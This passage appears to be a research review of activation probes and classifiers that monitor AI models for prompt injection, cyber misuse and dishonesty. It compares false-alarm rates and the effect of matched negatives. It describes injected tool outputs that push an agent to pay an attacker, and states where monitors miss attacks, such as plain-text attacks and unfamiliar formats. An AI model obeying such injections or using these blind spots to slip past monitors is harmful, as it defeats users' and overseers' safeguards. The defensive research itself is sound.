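| Ordinary documents | 949,000 | 949 (0.1%) | 949 (0.1%) |
| Share of alarms that are attacks | | 3.5% | 21.6% |

More generally, let p be the share of documents that contain an attack, r the share of attacks that the monitor catches, and f its false-alarm rate on harmless documents. The share of alarms that are correct is

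pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

When p is tiny, this share depends mostly on f. In the example, catching every attack would add only 50 correct alarms, while monitor B avoids 22,500 false ones by handling look-alikes better. A test with equal numbers of attacks and ordinary documents would not reveal this difference between the monitors, because over 99% of the alarms from either one would be correct.

The damage from a false alarm depends on how the system responds to it. If the monitor blocks the request, a harmless user gets a refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that needs more computation. The first classifier can flag more traffic because its false alarms lead to a second check instead of a refusal, though these checks still take time and money. This design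 needed 5.4 times less extra computation than an earlier system of similar robustness.

### Comparing an attack with its clean twin

The prompt-injection probes that Kale and Vishwanath study could serve as this kind of first filter. An injection here is any instruction in a software tool's output, such as an email or a file, to do something the agent's user didn't request. The researchers collected examples in AgentDojo, a simulated environment with banking, office, Slack and travel-booking applications, recording about 23,000 runs for each of six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. The probes read the activation at the last token before each of the agent's replies and predict whether the latest tool output contains an injection.

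The standard method takes all its examples from runs that contain an attack. The positives are the moments just after the agent reads the injection, and the negatives are the other moments in the same runs. In AgentDojo, injections arrive at predictable steps and usually make the tool output longer, so a classifier without access to the model scored an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 using only position and text lengths. A classifier using position alone scored 0.80 to 0.86. Testing on new runs doesn't expose this shortcut, because they have the same structure.

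The persona prompts that misled several lie detectors were a similar confounder with a similar remedy. Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in a run of the same task without an injection. They also wrote harmless text with the same formatting as the attack. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a December bill, and the agent opens the file.

| Test case | What the file contains besides the bill | Should the probe flag it? |
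|---|---|---|
| Real attack | A formatted block, signed with the user's name, that asks the agent to send money to the attacker | Yes |
| Plain-text attack | The same request without the block | Yes |
| Clean twin | Nothing | No |
| Harmless look-alike | The same block with a notice that a meeting has moved | No |
| Harmless instruction | A sentence for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop | No |

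The clean twin appears at the same position in the conversation as the attack, so a probe can't use position to tell them apart. The look-alike also has the same formatting and a similar length. The AUROC of the classifier without access to the model fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 against clean twins, and to between 0.59 and 0.65 against look-alikes.

### What the added examples changed

Kale and Vishwanath then added clean twins and look-alikes to the training data as matched negatives. They also added the other moments of the clean runs, and used plain-text attacks as positives. They tested the probes on new tasks in applications seen in training, then trained on two applications and tested on the other two. The table gives medians over the six models, with each probe at its default threshold of 0.5 predicted probability.

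| | Familiar applications, standard probe | Familiar applications, matched negatives | New applications, standard probe | New applications, matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, attack against clean twin | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Clean twins flagged | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes flagged | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions flagged | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
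| Plain-text attacks flagged | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The standard probe usually gave the attack a higher score than its clean twin, so it had learned something about the injection. But both scores were often above the threshold, and the probe raised an alarm on most of the clean files. On the standard test, all the probes scored close to 1, so that test couldn't have shown which one was better.

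The new probe also used a different training procedure, regularised logistic regression. A probe trained this way on the standard data still flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes in familiar applications, so most of the improvement on these cases came from the added examples.

Harmless instructions are a harder test because none of the probes were trained on any. The drop in false alarms from 90% to 33% shows that what the probe learned from the matched negatives generalizes beyond those specific examples. But false alarms on a third of harmless instructions would still be a serious problem for an agent that reads office email, where people constantly ask each other to do things.

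AgentDojo has another confounder that these comparisons don't remove. It reuses one attacker account in each application, for example the same bank account number throughout the banking tasks. The number appears in attacks but not in twins or look-alikes, so a probe could learn to recognise it. The probe still ranked attacks above their twins in new applications, which have different accounts, with an AUROC of 0.92, so the account numbers can't be the whole explanation.

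### Which addition removes which shortcut

To measure the effect of each addition separately, Kale and Vishwanath trained the same classifier on the standard data plus one kind of example at a time. They used the same layer throughout, so the figures differ slightly from those above. The first three columns cover familiar applications and the last covers new ones.

| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged | Plain-text attacks flagged, new applications |
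|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard data | 57% | 96% | 85% | 87% |
| Plus clean moments from other positions | 45% | 94% | 80% | 83% |
| Plus clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% | 76% |
| Plus look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% | 60% |
| Plus clean twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% | 26% | 56% |
| Plus plain-text attacks | 64% | 96% | 87% | 89% |
| All additions | 17% | 11% | 33% | 58% |

Clean twins mainly remove the position shortcut. Adding the same number of clean moments from other positions helped much less, so the benefit came from matching the attacks and not just from having more negatives. Look-alikes remove the formatting shortcut, which clean twins hardly affect. The monitor's performance on harmless instructions improves with either addition and most with both, perhaps because these instructions share the attack's position and some of its commanding tone.

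The additions were also fairly small. In familiar applications, each model's standard data already had 12,457 to 18,588 negatives. The researchers added a twin and a look-alike for each of 445 to 584 attacks, plus 611 to 779 moments from clean runs.

A matched negative corrects only for the features it shares with the attack. The training look-alikes all used the same one of AgentDojo's six attack formats. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two of the other formats, the new probe flagged 49% of them in familiar applications, compared with 11% in the format it was trained on. In training, those two formats had appeared only in attacks, so the probe may have learned to associate them with attacks. The researchers suggest adding look-alikes in every format.

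### The cost in new applications

Matched negatives reduced false alarms in new applications too, but detection of plain-text attacks at the default threshold fell from 95% to 58%. In the ablation, adding the look-alikes alone reduced detection from 87% to 60%, which suggests they were the main cause. Adding plain-text attacks to the training data did little to restore detection.

The standard probe's 95% is less impressive than it seems, because that probe also flagged 82% of harmless instructions. The new probe ranked plain-text attacks above their matched harmless examples more reliably, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.78. Its scores were lower overall in new applications, so many attacks scored above their matched examples but below the 0.5 threshold. At least part of the loss therefore comes from where the threshold was set rather than from an inability to tell the two apart.

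Kale and Vishwanath also tried two stricter thresholds, which a company could set without any examples of attacks. One flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the applications used for training, and the other flags 1% in the application where the probe will be used. An attack counts as successful if the agent did what the attacker wanted. The table gives the median share of successful attacks that each probe flagged.

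| Threshold set on | Tested in | Standard probe | Matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training applications | Familiar applications | 79% | 95% |
| Training applications | New applications | 80% | 82% |
| The new application's own traffic | New applications | 87% | 74% |

Most of the gain in the first row came from changing the classifier, since the new one reached 91% with the standard data alone. In the last row, the standard probe did better at a similar false-alarm rate. The strict threshold in that row is above the scores of most clean twins, so the position shortcut causes few false alarms, while most successful attacks still score above the threshold.

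This weakens the case for matched negatives in traffic with few look-alikes, but they still help where look-alikes are common. With the threshold set on the training applications, the standard probe flagged 22% of look-alikes in familiar applications and 52% in new ones, while the probe trained with matched negatives flagged 2% and 12%. Results also differed widely between models, which the medians don't show. When each probe's threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of clean twins in new applications, matched negatives raised the share of attacks caught from 30% to 82% in Gemma-4-31B but lowered it from 59% to 54% in Nemotron-Nano-9B.

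The researchers estimate how many second checks each probe would trigger if 1% of tool outputs contained an attack. At the default threshold in familiar applications, the standard probe would trigger 315,000 checks per million outputs and the new one 74,000. At one second per check, that is about 88 hours compared with 21. If one in ten normal outputs contained a harmless instruction, the counts would rise to 374,000 and 102,000. Real attacks are probably rarer than 1% in many settings, which would make false alarms an even larger share of the checks.

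For comparison, a simple text filter counts words and word pairs in the latest tool output, without using the model's activations. When trained with the matched examples, it flagged only 4% of look-alikes in familiar applications, down from 81%, and it separated attacks from clean twins at least as well as the probe. The probe's good results on formatted attacks are therefore weak evidence that it uses information found only in the activations, since the attack's wording may be enough to detect it in AgentDojo.

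The probe did better than the text filter once the formatting was removed. In new applications, its AUROC for distinguishing plain-text attacks from their clean twins was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the filter. The probe's threshold from the training applications also carried over better to new ones, where the probe flagged 82% of successful attacks and the filter flagged 38%.

### Expert-labelled hard negatives at Google DeepMind

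Requests for help with cyberattacks also have many harmless look-alikes, because attackers and defenders ask about the same weaknesses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect the harmful requests. The work informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini.

The researchers call the harmless look-alikes "hard negatives". Security experts collected and labelled short examples, such as requests to explain how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax happened or to check code for vulnerabilities. Another set consists of generated conversations that discuss security over several turns but never become malicious. They resemble a set of attack conversations that start innocently and gradually turn harmful, so a monitor should not be able to distinguish the two sets by topic or number of turns.

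The table compares the researchers' selected probe with a simple linear probe and with two Gemini models that read the text of the request.

| | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Short hard negatives flagged | Hard-negative conversations flagged | Short attack requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 8.6% |
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 1.1% | 11.4% | 8.2% | 13.7% |
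| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.1% | 16.0% |

The selected probe missed the same share of short attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash and flagged about half as many short hard negatives. But the test sets seem to have been small. The published figures for these four classifiers are consistent with totals of 149 short hard negatives and 61 conversations. With those totals, the counts would be 10 false alarms against 21 for the short requests and 7 against 12 for the conversations.

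The probe flagged hard negatives nearly ten times as often as ordinary coding prompts. At these rates, hard negatives would cause most false alarms only if they made up more than about 9% of harmless traffic. On a general service, where few people ask about security, ordinary prompts would cause more false alarms than hard negatives.

Kramár and colleagues weight a false alarm on an ordinary prompt at 50, a missed attack at 5 and a false alarm on a hard negative at 2, because they want almost no false alarms on ordinary prompts but accept occasional ones on hard negatives. The weights have a large effect. An earlier version weighted a missed attack at 1 instead of 5, which led to a higher threshold. The design selected under those weights flagged only 2.0% of short hard negatives but missed 16.7% of short attacks.

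A company that serves security professionals would need different weights, because hard negatives would make up much of its normal traffic. It would also need to include them in the data it uses to set the threshold. Kramár and colleagues list hard negatives among their training and test data but not among the validation data they used to choose thresholds.

These hard negatives are less closely matched than clean twins. A request to "Explain how the 2017 Equifax breach" worked differs from "How do I execute a SQL injection attack" in tense and in the user's goal, as well as in harm, so a probe could learn that questions about past events are harmless. The main results compare probe designs, not training sets with and without hard negatives, so they can't show how much the expert examples contributed.

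When the selected probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% or so to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weighted error was lower than for either classifier alone. Combining them could also beat Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty in the error rates was large.

### Harmless passages in harmful conversations

Conversations that involve misuse usually also contain harmless passages, such as refusals or unrelated work. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) used those passages as negative examples when training a monitor for Beam, Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter model. Another language model divided each conversation into chunks of one request, action or explanation and labelled each chunk under a written policy. The training data had about 234,000 harmful chunks and 807,000 harmless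 ones.

To test whether this helped, the researchers trained otherwise identical probes with either a label for each chunk or a single label for the whole conversation. The table shows partial AUROCs, which cover only false-alarm rates up to 10% and are scaled like ordinary AUROCs.

| Training labels | Finding harmful requests | Finding harmful assistance | Finding conversations with any harm |
|---|---|---|---|
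| One for each chunk | 0.900 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
| One for each conversation | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.958 |

The results were similar at two other learning rates. Using a single label for the whole conversation doesn't train a probe to separate a harmful request from the refusal that follows it, because both are labelled harmful. The probe can still detect that a conversation involves misuse, perhaps from its subject. With chunk labels, the refusal becomes a negative example with the same subject and conversation history as the harmful request.

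At a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test data. Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text, detected 72.7%. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on over a million labels from the same procedure that labelled the test data, while Kimi K3 received only the policy as instructions.

Alfano and colleagues also report false alarms separately for different kinds of harmless text:

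| Harmless material | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Chunks in entirely harmless conversations | 0.80% |
| Harmless chunks in conversations with misuse | 21.0% |
| Ordinary coding sessions | 0.56% |
| Single requests about security | 5.73% |

About 96% of the false alarms on chunks came from conversations that also contained misuse, judging by the first two rows and the overall rate of 10.8% for harmless chunks. The researchers inspected some of these chunks and found that many seemed harmful, so the labels may have been wrong. False alarms of this kind are also less serious, because the user has already asked for something harmful. They still matter if the company wants to stop the harmful passages but let a safe reply through.

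The last two rows show the usual problem with near neighbours. The monitor flagged single security requests ten times as often as whole coding sessions, even though a session gives it many more chances to raise a false alarm. On single requests, all three language models that read the text did slightly better than the probe at low false-alarm rates.

Kale and Vishwanath's standard negatives also came from elsewhere in the attacked conversations, which left position as a shortcut. Similarly, harmful chunks in the cyber data might tend to come later or be longer than harmless ones. A classifier using only position and length would show how much those clues can explain. A clean twin could be the same conversation with proof that the user has permission to test the system.

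The training data also needs to resemble the traffic the monitor will screen. A probe trained only on generated conversations had a partial AUROC of 0.937 on new conversations from the same source, but 0.698 on conversations from real use and outside vendors. Training on a similar number of chunks from all these sources raised the score on real and vendor conversations to 0.836 and lowered the score on generated ones only to 0.930.

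### When there are only a few positive examples

Some behaviours are so rare that a researcher may have only a handful of positive examples and thousands of negatives. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether probes work better when trained on all the negatives or on only as many as there are positives. They trained probes to detect spam in Gemma 2 9B and dishonest answers in Llama 3.3 70B.

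Extra negative examples helped most when there were few positive ones. With 1 to 10 positives, using all the negatives raised the AUROC of the five best kinds of probe by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007.

The results were less clear when the researchers tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails. Training with all the negatives and 1 to 10 positives raised the AUROC by 0.012, but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the share of spam that the probes caught fell by 3.1 percentage points. The drop matters more for deployment, because a monitor for rare events has to work at low false-alarm rates.

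Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write extra positives. Doubling the number of positives this way helped about as much as doubling it with real ones, but performance got worse with 10 or 20 times as many. They suggest that the probes began to learn the style of the generated text. If so, generating negatives in the same style might remove this confounder.

The study varied the number of negatives but did not choose them to resemble the positives. Kale and Vishwanath's ablation suggests that this choice matters too, since clean twins reduced false alarms much more than the same number of other clean moments. A researcher with ten examples of dishonesty could keep the thousands of ordinary negatives and add ten honest replies to the same questions under the same pressure. Comparing the resulting monitor with one trained on ten extra ordinary negatives instead would show whether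 matching helps when positives are this scarce.
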